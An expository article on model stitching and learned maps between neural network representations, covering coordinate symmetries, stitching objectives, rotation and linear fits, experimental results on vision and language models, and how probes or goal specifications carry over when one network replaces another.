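# Model stitching and learned mappings between neural network representations

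## Internal representations and the problem of carrying a goal between networks

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Two networks trained separately can give nearly the same outputs while computing quite different intermediate numbers. In model stitching and related methods, researchers look for a map that converts one network's intermediate numbers into another's. They use these maps to compare networks and to move monitoring tools from a network to its replacement. The maps also bear on a problem in the theory of artificial agents, which is what happens to a goal that refers to the contents of one model of the world when a different model replaces it.

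### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network is a chain of layers. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, write the standard layer in two steps. The layer takes a vector h from the layer before it, multiplies h by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and then applies a nonlinear function φ to every entry:

z = Wh + b,  h_next = φ(z)

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights, and training adjusts them. A network is "frozen" when its weights no longer change, though researchers can still run it or fit new parts around it.

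At each layer, a network computes a vector for its input, called the activation vector or representation of that input. A representation with 512 entries is a point in 512-dimensional space, with the entries as its coordinates. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, as in the first step above. Affine maps are also the usual first choice for connecting two networks.

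Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a shared running total, called the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer reads this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, does its computation, and adds the result back in. The residual stream does no processing itself, but the layers communicate through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

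Probes and steering vectors both work directly on a network's representations. A probe is a linear function that computes a score for some concept from a representation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe computes the product w·h at each token of the prompt, where w is a learned vector and h is the representation, then averages the results and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a set threshold. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. A steering vector is added to a representation to change the network's behaviour. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), this means replacing h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Both w and v are expressed in one particular network's coordinates.

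### Why equally good networks can have different coordinates

The coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary, and a short calculation shows why. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, begin with two layers and no nonlinear function between them. Take any invertible matrix g, multiply the first layer's output by it, and build its inverse into the second layer:

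f(x) = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂g⁻¹(gW₁x + gb₁) + b₂

The right-hand side is a network with different weights (gW₁, gb₁ and W₂g⁻¹). It represents each input as gh instead of h, but produces the same output as the original network.

For example, let h = (3, 1), and let the next layer compute 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating the representation by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3). If the next layer's weights also change from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), its output is still (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 7. But a probe that reads the first coordinate returns 3 before the rotation and −1 after it, because the value it measured has moved to the second coordinate.

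Nonlinear functions reduce this freedom. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU first. Zhao and colleagues list the transformations that common functions still permit. With ReLU, one can reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number, compensating in the next layer. With the hyperbolic tangent, one can reorder them and flip their signs.

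The residual stream of a transformer has much more freedom, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices. The main complication is normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer uses it. One common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) restates the resulting theorem that, for any rotation or reflection R, multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by R and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R leaves the transformer's function unchanged. Han (2026) notes in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* that many models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising, and that only some rotations then preserve the function. One can avoid this restriction by first absorbing the gains into the neighbouring matrices, as McCann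 (2026) does for a small transformer in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained transformers of about 200 million parameters with a normalisation step that treats all coordinates alike, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix. The test loss, about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), changed much less than it does between training runs with different random starting weights.

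The same experiments also show that training affects some coordinates differently from others. In a typical layer of the standard model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the model's features lay in random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect the cause is the optimizer, Adam, which rescales its updates for each coordinate separately, but they do not consider this settled.

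Whatever the optimizer favours, it does not seem to align the representations of separate training runs. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. For pairs of copies, McCann fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's representations onto the other's. These rotations lay at an average distance of 31.99 from the identity (the rotation that does nothing), while the expected distance for a random rotation is 32.00. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy. This model rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Applied unchanged to the later layers of the other copies, it reconstructed their representations worse than a constant guess at the mean. After the fitted rotation, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. Pythia-70m is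 tiny by present standards, and all nine copies share one architecture. Networks with different architectures often differ in width, and then no ordinary rotation can match them coordinate for coordinate.

### A goal written in one network's features

Suppose someone has written a specification U for an existing network. U is a rule that assigns values or labels to states described in that network's features, such as a utility function, which scores states by how desirable they are, or a simple probe. If a new network then replaces the old one, applying U to the new network's representations gives meaningless numbers, like the −1 in the example above, or fails because the vectors have the wrong length.

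A map T from new representations to old ones offers a way out. To value a new state, translate it with T and apply U to the translation. The combined rule is written U∘T, "U composed with T":

T : new representations → old representations
U : old representations → values
U∘T : new representations → values

The map T runs from the new network to the old one because U accepts only old representations. If U is a probe, U(h) = w·h + c, and T is affine, T(h′) = Ah′ + a, then U(T(h′)) = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·a + c). This is another probe, with weights Aᵀw, that takes the new network's representations directly as input. For the rotated network in the example, undoing the quarter turn changes the probe's weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the probe again returns 3.

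This formulation comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its ontology, meaning its model of its environment. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent whose model is based on classical physics might have the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, which may contain no reference to atoms, it is unclear how the agent should score a state. Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the difficulty, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a sensory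 signal is only a proxy for those.

De Blanc then gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for translations in both directions between the old and new models that would let each model reproduce the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor mapped to the two ends of the old one, and the new middle square mapped to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. Composing the old goal with this translation assigns a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as intended.

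The success depends on the goal as well as on the translation. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle square a value of about 0.5. The translation would still describe how the two corridors correspond just as well as before, but this second goal depends on a distinction that the translation blurs.

De Blanc worked from the complete rules of both models and acknowledged that his method was not computationally tractable for large ones. Learned maps between neural networks are the empirical counterpart. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the two representations of each input, and fits T to these pairs instead of comparing the models' rules. These experiments mostly use classifiers and language models, and a probe often serves as U.

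A mild version of the crisis already occurs in routine model updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained safety probes on two language models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived but moved to another direction. In a targeted test, realigning the activations without any new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. The two networks were closely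 related and the same size, which is about the easiest setting for a map.

### Whether a map exists, and what it preserves

No map T, however complicated, can reproduce U if two inputs that U valued differently in the old network have the same representation in the new one, because U∘T must give both the same value. If there is no such pair, some function will reproduce U on the inputs at hand, but it may be little better than a lookup table. Researchers therefore look for a map of a simple kind and test it on inputs they did not use to fit it. Yamins and Nayebi, for example, call two networks weakly equivalent at a layer if a single affine map that never merges two different vectors carries one network's representation to the other's for every input in the task. They add that real networks almost never meet this condition exactly, so in practice the question is how large the error is. Wentworth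 and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation between the internal variables of two agents that make the same predictions.

To measure task performance, one can feed T's output into the remaining layers of the old network and test how well the combination does its job. Stitching layers, small trained maps that join two frozen networks, are based on this idea. Close resemblance between representations does not ensure good performance. Han corrupted a language model and then trained it until its internal representations scored about 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the original's on CKA, a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was still between 100 and 10,000 times the original's. Training the corrupted model to match the original's outputs brought its perplexity to within about 1 per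 cent of the original's, and the two models' top predictions agreed 98 per cent of the time, although its representations were no better aligned than before.

Preserving a specification instead requires that U(T(h′)) equal U(h) whenever h′ and h are the new and old representations of the same situation. The map must therefore preserve the goal-relevant distinctions, which are the differences between situations to which U gives different values. Suppose a network labels photographs of animals by species, and the specification depends on whether the animal is injured. A map could discard all information about injury without lowering the species classifier's accuracy, or it could preserve that information perfectly while garbling the species.

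If the specification U is linear with weight vector w, and T misses the old representation h by an error vector e, so that T(h′) = h + e, then the value of U is off by w·e. For an error of a given size, the effect on U is largest when e is parallel to w and zero when e is perpendicular to it.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a practical case of this among six language models from four families. They fitted maps between the models on anchors, which are inputs shown to both networks as reference points, and then used the maps to transfer probes from one model to another. Flexible maps, including small neural networks, fitted the anchors more closely than a plain rotation did, even with as many as 20,000 anchor sentences, but they transferred the probes less well. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps compressing some directions more than others,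 which distorted the probes' directions three to seven times as much as the rotation did.

Their results also showed a problem that improving T would not fix. One of their probes predicts sycophancy, which they define as a model changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion, so the correct label depends on which model is answering. On a shared set of prompts where the user's opinion conflicted with the models' own answers, the models agreed only weakly about which prompts deserved the label (kappa = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Even a perfect translation of the old probe would still have predicted the old model's behaviour.

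## Stitching two frozen networks with a trained layer

Model stitching tests a map between two networks by running it inside one of them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and others have since extended it to large vision models and language models.

### The procedure

The network that supplies the representation is the source, and the network whose remaining layers use it is the receiver. When the aim is to carry a specification to a new network, that network is the source and the old one is the receiver. The experiment has five steps:

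1. Cut the source after a chosen layer and keep the part before the cut. For an input x, this part outputs the representation s(x).
2. Cut the receiver at a chosen layer and keep the part after the cut, G. If r(x) is the receiver's own representation at that point, then G(r(x)) is its ordinary output.
3. Insert a stitching layer S between the two parts. The stitched network computes F(x) = G(S(s(x))).
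4. Freeze every original weight and train S alone.
5. Compare F with the receiver alone on inputs that played no part in the training.

The gap in the last step is the stitching penalty. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define it as

penalty = min over S of L(G∘S∘s) − L(G∘r)

where L is the error or loss on the task and S ranges over a chosen family of simple functions. If the receiver alone misclassifies 5 per cent of images and the stitched network 8 per cent, the penalty is 3 points. A negative penalty means that the source's representation serves the receiver better than its own does.

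In practice, researchers train S by gradient descent, which doesn't reach the exact minimum and can stop at a poor solution. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trained the same kind of stitch from 50 random starting points and found that most runs reached similar accuracy but some got stuck. A large measured penalty is therefore weak evidence that no good map exists.

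### Task loss matching and direct matching

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways to train the layer. Task loss matching uses a labelled dataset and adjusts S until the stitched network gives the right answers:

minimise over S: (1/n) Σ ℓ(G(S(s(xᵢ))), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ and ℓ is the task's loss function, such as cross-entropy for classification. Gradients pass back through G without changing its weights. Replacing the labels with the receiver's own output probabilities trains the stitched network to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both versions and saw no difference in their main observations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the two can behave differently and treated them as separate objectives.

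Direct matching uses neither the labels nor G. It fits S so that its output is close to the receiver's own representation of the same input:

minimise over S: (1/n) Σ ‖S(s(xᵢ)) − r(xᵢ)‖²

If S is linear, this problem has an exact solution. When the rows of a matrix A are the source's representations and the rows of a matrix B are the receiver's, the best matrix for S is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix).

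Task loss matching lets S output any vector that G turns into the right answer, even one unlike anything the receiver produces by itself. Success does not show that the two original representations contain the same information, as *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) points out. Direct matching, by contrast, penalises errors in every direction, including directions that the later layers ignore, and Athanasiadis and colleagues consider it too harsh for that reason.

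This harshness is useful for a specification that reads the receiver at the cut. A translation error e shifts the output of a probe with weights w by w·e, which is at most ‖w‖‖e‖ in magnitude. Direct matching penalizes e, so it gives some protection to every probe at the cut, including probes not yet written. Task loss matching does not limit e, so it gives no such bound.

### The size of the stitching layer

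Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks, which represent an image as a grid with a vector at each position. An 8 by 8 grid with 64 numbers at each position holds 4,096 numbers, so a full matrix from one such grid to another would have about 16.8 million entries. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the vector at every position by the same 64 by 64 matrix, which has only 4,096 entries. The equivalent for a transformer is to apply the same affine map to every token. For the vision transformers that Bansal and colleagues stitched, the map's matrix was 768 by 768.

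Neither kind of layer can move information between positions or tokens, which Bansal and colleagues regard as an advantage. Shuffling a representation's positions in the same way for every image destroys the spatial structure that later layers rely on, but leaves the similarity measure CKA unchanged. A 1×1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle, so the stitching penalty increases. Bansal and colleagues also tried convolutions with windows of up to 9×9, which can use neighbouring positions, and the test error hardly changed.

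The layer has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make up for whatever the source lacked, so the experiment would reveal little about the source. Retraining the whole upper part of a network has this problem. Bansal and colleagues found that it could fail to distinguish a trained source from one with random weights. To check their own stitching layers, they stitched an untrained source to a trained receiver. The penalty was high at deep cuts, as it should be, but low at the first few layers. A low penalty near the input is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, since even random layers pass on enough of the image there.

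### The first results on image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, as the receiver. Their three sources had a similar structure, but one was trained on ImageNet (labelled photographs of objects), one on Places (labelled photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitching layer by task loss matching on ImageNet and measured how often the network's first answer was wrong. AlexNet alone had an error of 43 per cent.

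| Cut at layer | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error exceeded 99 per cent, so the networks' coordinates were incompatible even where their content was nearly interchangeable. The worst stitch had an error of 65 per cent, which was still far better than guessing among a thousand classes. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first layers compute generic image codes and the later layers are more specific to the task.

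Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test a broader claim, that good networks learn similar representations. They contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the first sentence of Tolstoy's novel, in which all successful networks are alike. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The designs included convolutional networks with five to 164 layers and a vision transformer. They could stitch the two networks in each pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points.

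Networks trained with different methods could also be stitched together. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with ordinary supervision, and the penalty stayed within about 5 points. In other experiments, layers from a better network improved the network that received them. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

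Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to separate animals from objects, then stitched it to a receiver that sorts the same images into ten classes. The first half of the source's layers served about as well as the receiver's own, so those layers still held what the receiver needed to tell a cat from a dog, a distinction the source's training did not require. The later layers did less well. A specification that depends on a distinction the new network never had to make would presumably be more likely to work if the networks are stitched at an early layer. But Bansal and colleagues note that classes are hard to separate linearly in early layers, so a simple probe may not be able to read the distinction there.

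Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two training objectives on three convolutional networks, again pairing copies with different starting weights. With task loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 (a 20-layer network) was nearly as accurate as the receiver at most cuts. Its accuracy was lowest at the cut just after the first convolution, at 80 per cent of the receiver's. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. The most reliable method was to start from the direct matching solution and then train on the task loss.

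### Stitching compared with similarity indices

Both 2021 papers argue that stitching reveals things that similarity indices miss. An index such as CKA compares representations without running the rest of either network. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though a stitching layer can discard those coordinates. In their experiments, CKA between a supervised network and one trained without labels ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

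Csiszárik and colleagues produced such a mismatch deliberately. They stitched a network to itself, starting from a layer that left its input unchanged, and trained the layer to keep accuracy high while lowering the CKA between its output and the original representation. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. Their ordinary stitches between different ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. When they started from the least-squares solution and trained the stitch on the task loss, it reproduced less of the receiver's representation as performance improved.

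*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two kinds of measure by deriving an upper bound on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based. Even with such a bound, an index may still be a poor guide to which layers to join. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for good joins between a small and a large version of Swin, a vision transformer, and also fine-tuned the stitched networks. Of a set of joins that gave a good trade-off between accuracy and computation, CKA would have picked 5.5 per cent, the direct matching error 33.3 per cent and their own method 88.9 per cent. Their method trains a linear classifier on each layer and compares the two networks' predicted class probabilities, so it too measures similarity with respect to the labels.

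These results support stitching as a test of whether one network can use another's representation for a given task. They do not show that the differences CKA detects are unimportant in general. Bansal and colleagues call the differences between their supervised and self-supervised networks superficial because they lie in directions that do not matter for classification, but a specification may well depend on one of those directions.

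### How a small mismatch grows in the receiver

The collapses under direct matching may seem odd, since the method brings the translated vector as close as possible to the one the receiver expects. The explanation lies in what the remaining layers do to the error. Suppose the stitching layer outputs r + e instead of r. For a small e, the change in the receiver's output is approximately

G(r + e) − G(r) ≈ Je

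where J is the matrix of G's sensitivities to small changes in its input. It is the product of one such matrix for each remaining layer. If every layer stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2, an error in that direction grows 1.4-fold over two layers and about 38-fold over twenty. Other directions shrink. If G multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, the errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are the same size at the cut, but at the output one is a hundred times larger than the other. Direct matching treats them as equal.

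In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two large vision models with 24 layers each: DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. After direct matching, the average distance between the translated and the expected representation was around 0.001 at the cut. The distance was substantially larger at the receiver's last layer, especially when the cut was near the input and the error had many layers to pass through.

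Their remedy, final feature matching, compares the two vectors after the remaining layers have processed them:

minimise over S: (1/n) Σ ‖G(S(s(xᵢ))) − G(r(xᵢ))‖²

G here ends at the receiver's final features, before any classifier. For small errors this objective is roughly ‖Je‖², so it penalises an error in each direction according to how much it changes the final features. Like direct matching, it needs no labels. The objective greatly reduced the final distance for cuts near the input and kept the distance at the cut about as small as direct matching did.

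### Stitching large vision models

Mai and colleagues tested the objectives on satellite photographs in 62 categories, with a small two-layer network as the stitching layer. They scored each network trained without labels by fitting a linear classifier to its final features, using labelled images. DINOv2 alone reached 46.7 per cent and SigLIP2 alone 53.5 per cent. The table shows the accuracy with DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the receiver, at five of the six cuts they tried.

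| Training of the stitching layer | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 49.4 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Final feature matching | 51.4 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Task loss matching | 25.1 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Final feature matching, then task loss | 51.7 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

With final feature matching, the stitched network was more accurate than both of the networks it combined at layers 10, 18 and 22, although the stitching layer was trained without labels. The largest gain over SigLIP2 was 2.6 points, or about 42 of the 1,612 test images, so the exact figures deserve little weight. When SigLIP2 was the source instead, the stitched network never matched SigLIP2 alone.

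A stitching layer trained to imitate the receiver can improve on it. A perfect imitation would score exactly what the receiver scores, so any gain must come from the remaining mismatch, which lets some of the source's own information reach the output. Mai and colleagues suggest that stitching may benefit from such a mismatch. That is good for a classifier but not for a translation, which is meant to give the receiver's features for the situation at hand. If a specification relies on those features, a stitched network that outperforms the receiver is giving it different features from the ones it was written for.

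Task loss matching on its own did very badly at layer 2. Mai and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties, since the signal from the labels has to travel back through 22 frozen layers to reach a randomly initialised one. Starting instead from the layer produced by final feature matching doubled the accuracy to 51.7 per cent, so the information had already been available. The form of the stitching layer also mattered at layer 2, where a purely linear one reached only 26.1 per cent after the same two-stage training. At layer 10, the linear layer did as well as the small network.

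A stitching layer trained on labels also adapts the network to the task, which could account for some of the high figures in the last row. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer into each model by itself. At layer 22, this raised DINOv2 to 69.9 per cent and SigLIP2 to 68.9. The stitched network reached 71.8, so combining the models added about two points, compared with six at layer 14.

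When SigLIP2 was the source and DINOv2 the receiver, with the cut at layer 22, the stitched network's results on the satellite images matched those of the source's self-stitched control more often than the receiver's. Exactly one of the two controls was correct on 313 test images. On 202 of these, the stitched network and the source's control were both right or both wrong, and on the other 111 the stitched network matched the receiver's control in the same way. It also misclassified 40 images that both controls got right, even though its overall accuracy was higher than theirs.

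Training the stitching layer on 1.1 million general images, instead of images from the test task, changed accuracy at layer 22 by less than a percentage point in three of four comparisons and improved it by about two points in the fourth, so the map was not specific to one set of photographs. The quality of the source model mattered more. With the older model CLIP as the source and DINOv2 as the receiver, the stitched network reached 64.0 per cent at layer 22, well below DINOv2's own control. With the roles reversed, it reached 71.9 per cent. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak source may discard details that the receiver's later layers cannot recover.

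### Stitching language models of different architectures

Earlier stitches between frozen language models joined transformers to other transformers. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connected a transformer to a recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of storing information about every past token. The transformer was a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and the recurrent model was a version of RWKV with about 7 billion. Both models have a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, and they split text into tokens the same way, so they were about as easy to connect as two models with different architectures can be.

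Their adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model. The encoders convert both models' representations into a shared space, and the decoders convert them back. If x_A and x_B are the two models' representations of the same token and z_A and z_B are their encoded forms, the training objective is

‖D_A(z_A) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B) − x_B‖² + ‖z_A − z_B‖²

with a little random noise added before decoding. The first two terms require each model's representation to survive the round trip, and the third pulls the two encoded forms together. To translate from Pythia to RWKV, one encodes with Pythia's encoder and decodes with RWKV's. No term contains a task loss or the output of either model, so the method is closer to direct matching than to task loss matching. A single adapter serves all 32 layers. It has 268.5 million parameters, which is large for a stitching layer but only 1.9 per cent of the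 two models' combined size.

Kotama and colleagues tested the stitched models on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing gives about 25 per cent accuracy. The table also lists the share of variance in the receiver's representation at the cut that the translation explained.

| Model | Variance explained | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | | 65.3% | 81.0% |
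| RWKV alone | | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 layers of Pythia, then RWKV | 0.55 | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| 25 layers of Pythia, then RWKV | 0.61 | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then Pythia | 0.57 | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 25 layers of RWKV, then Pythia | 0.57 | 47.0% | 51.1% |

No stitched model matched Pythia, but several came close to RWKV, and one beat it on SciQ by a statistically significant margin. The receiver's layers contributed to the stitched models' accuracy. When Kotama and colleagues connected Pythia's first five layers directly to its output layer, accuracy fell to 26.8 and 30.5 per cent.

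The two stitches into Pythia explained the same share of variance, but their accuracy differed by 12 to 20 points. Part of the difference may come from the source, since the second model relies on RWKV for most of its computation. Even so, how closely a translation matched the receiver's representation on average poorly predicted how well the receiver could use it. Kotama and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Zhang and Xin (2026), whose linear map between two small Pythia models explained 88 per cent of the variance but made the receiver worse at multi-step reasoning questions.

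A plain affine map explained nearly as much variance as the adapter, about 0.49 against 0.56 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.54 against 0.58 from Pythia to RWKV. Replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points in the stitched models that ended in Pythia, but made little difference in those that ended in RWKV.

The adapter was trained on only 2,075 short passages of instructions and answers, and it performed much worse on other text. On similar instruction data, the stitched model, with five layers of Pythia followed by RWKV, had a perplexity of 3.85, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered this to 21.7, so at least part of the poor performance came from the adapter and its narrow training data. A specification passed through this adapter would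 have had the same problem in any situation unlike the instructions used to train the adapter.

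## Permutations, rotations, linear and nonlinear maps

Stitching layers range from a single matrix to a small neural network. How much a good fit shows about the similarity of two representations depends on how freely the map could reshape the source's to match the receiver's. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) use three families of map, each to test for a different kind of similarity. Permutations, which only reorder the coordinates, test whether single neurons in the two networks respond alike. Rotations test whether the representations have the same geometric shape, and unrestricted linear maps test whether they contain the same information.

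The table adds two more families and counts the numbers that a researcher can adjust when both networks have a width of 512.

| Family | What the map can do | Adjustable numbers | What a close fit shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder coordinates | None, only an order | Single neurons correspond |
| Permutation with positive scaling | Also multiply each coordinate by a positive number | 512 | Single neurons correspond, in different units |
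| Rotation or reflection | Turn or flip the whole space | 130,816 | Distances and angles between inputs agree |
| Linear | Also stretch and shear | 262,144 | Each receiver coordinate is a weighted sum of source coordinates |
| Nonlinear | Bend the space | No limit | The source keeps apart the inputs that the receiver keeps apart |

Researchers often subtract each network's average representation first, which reduces an affine map to a linear one.

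### Closed forms and a worked example

Linear maps and rotations both have exact solutions, so fitting them does not require gradient descent. Let the rows of A be the source's representations of n inputs, and the rows of B the receiver's, with the averages already subtracted. The least-squares matrix is A⁺B, as in direct matching. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries, whose strength λ the researcher chooses:

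minimise over M: ‖AM − B‖² + λ‖M‖²
M = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB

The penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which the source's representations vary little, where a fit could easily amplify noise.

Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

minimise over R: ‖AR − B‖², with RᵀR = I

The condition also allows reflections, and "rotation" covers both from here on. Expanding the square gives ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the error is smallest when the trace is largest. A singular value decomposition writes AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries, and the trace is largest when R = UVᵀ. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this solution to face recognition.

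Suppose a source represents four inputs as (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a receiver represents the same inputs as (0, 6), (0, −6), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The receiver's version is the source's after a quarter turn, with one axis tripled. Writing a matrix's rows between semicolons,

AᵀA = [8, 0; 0, 2]
AᵀB = [0, 24; −2, 0]

- Least squares gives M = [0, 3; −1, 0], which reproduces the receiver exactly.
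- Ridge regression with λ = 2 gives [0, 2.4; −0.5, 0]. The 3 has shrunk by a fifth and the 1 by half, because the source varies less along its second axis.
- For the rotation, U is the identity, Σ has 24 and 2 on its diagonal, and R = UVᵀ = [0, 1; −1, 0]. This is the quarter turn without the stretch, so it sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 6).

A specification that flags every state whose second coordinate in the receiver exceeds 4 catches the first input after the linear translation but misses it after the rotation. Both translations give the right order if the specification only ranks states by that coordinate.

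Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors also transform by different rules under a stretch, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. In the example, the source's steering vector (1, 0) becomes (0, 3) in the receiver, but a source probe with weights (1, 0) must become (0, 1/3) to keep its scores the same. Moving the probe with M would make every score nine times too large. Under a rotation, the two rules are the same, so one matrix works for both.

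Rotations require representations of equal width, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists among the method's main limitations. Kapoor and colleagues get around this by padding the narrower representation with zeros. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) instead reduces each model's representations to the same number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and then rotates all five models into one shared space. Accuracy at retrieving the matching representation on held-out inputs was between 0.77 and 0.99 for all twenty ordered pairs of models.

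### The symmetries that an architecture permits

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a general way to find the changes of coordinates that an architecture's nonlinear functions permit. For a nonlinear function σ, they collect every invertible matrix A for which there is an invertible matrix B with

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

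The next layer can then cancel the change by absorbing B⁻¹ into its weights. Every invertible matrix qualifies if σ is the identity, but only permutations qualify if σ is the sigmoid. For ReLU, the qualifying matrices are the permutations with positive scaling that Zhao and colleagues list.

ReLU singles out these maps because it sets negative numbers to zero one coordinate at a time. Let x = (3, −1), and let A swap the coordinates and double the original first coordinate. Applying A gives (−1, 6), which ReLU turns into (0, 6). In the opposite order, ReLU gives (3, 0), which A also turns into (0, 6). A quarter turn, by contrast, sends (3, −1) to (1, 3) and (3, −2) to (2, 3), and ReLU leaves both results unchanged. But if ReLU comes first, both inputs become (3, 0), and no later matrix can map them to different outputs.

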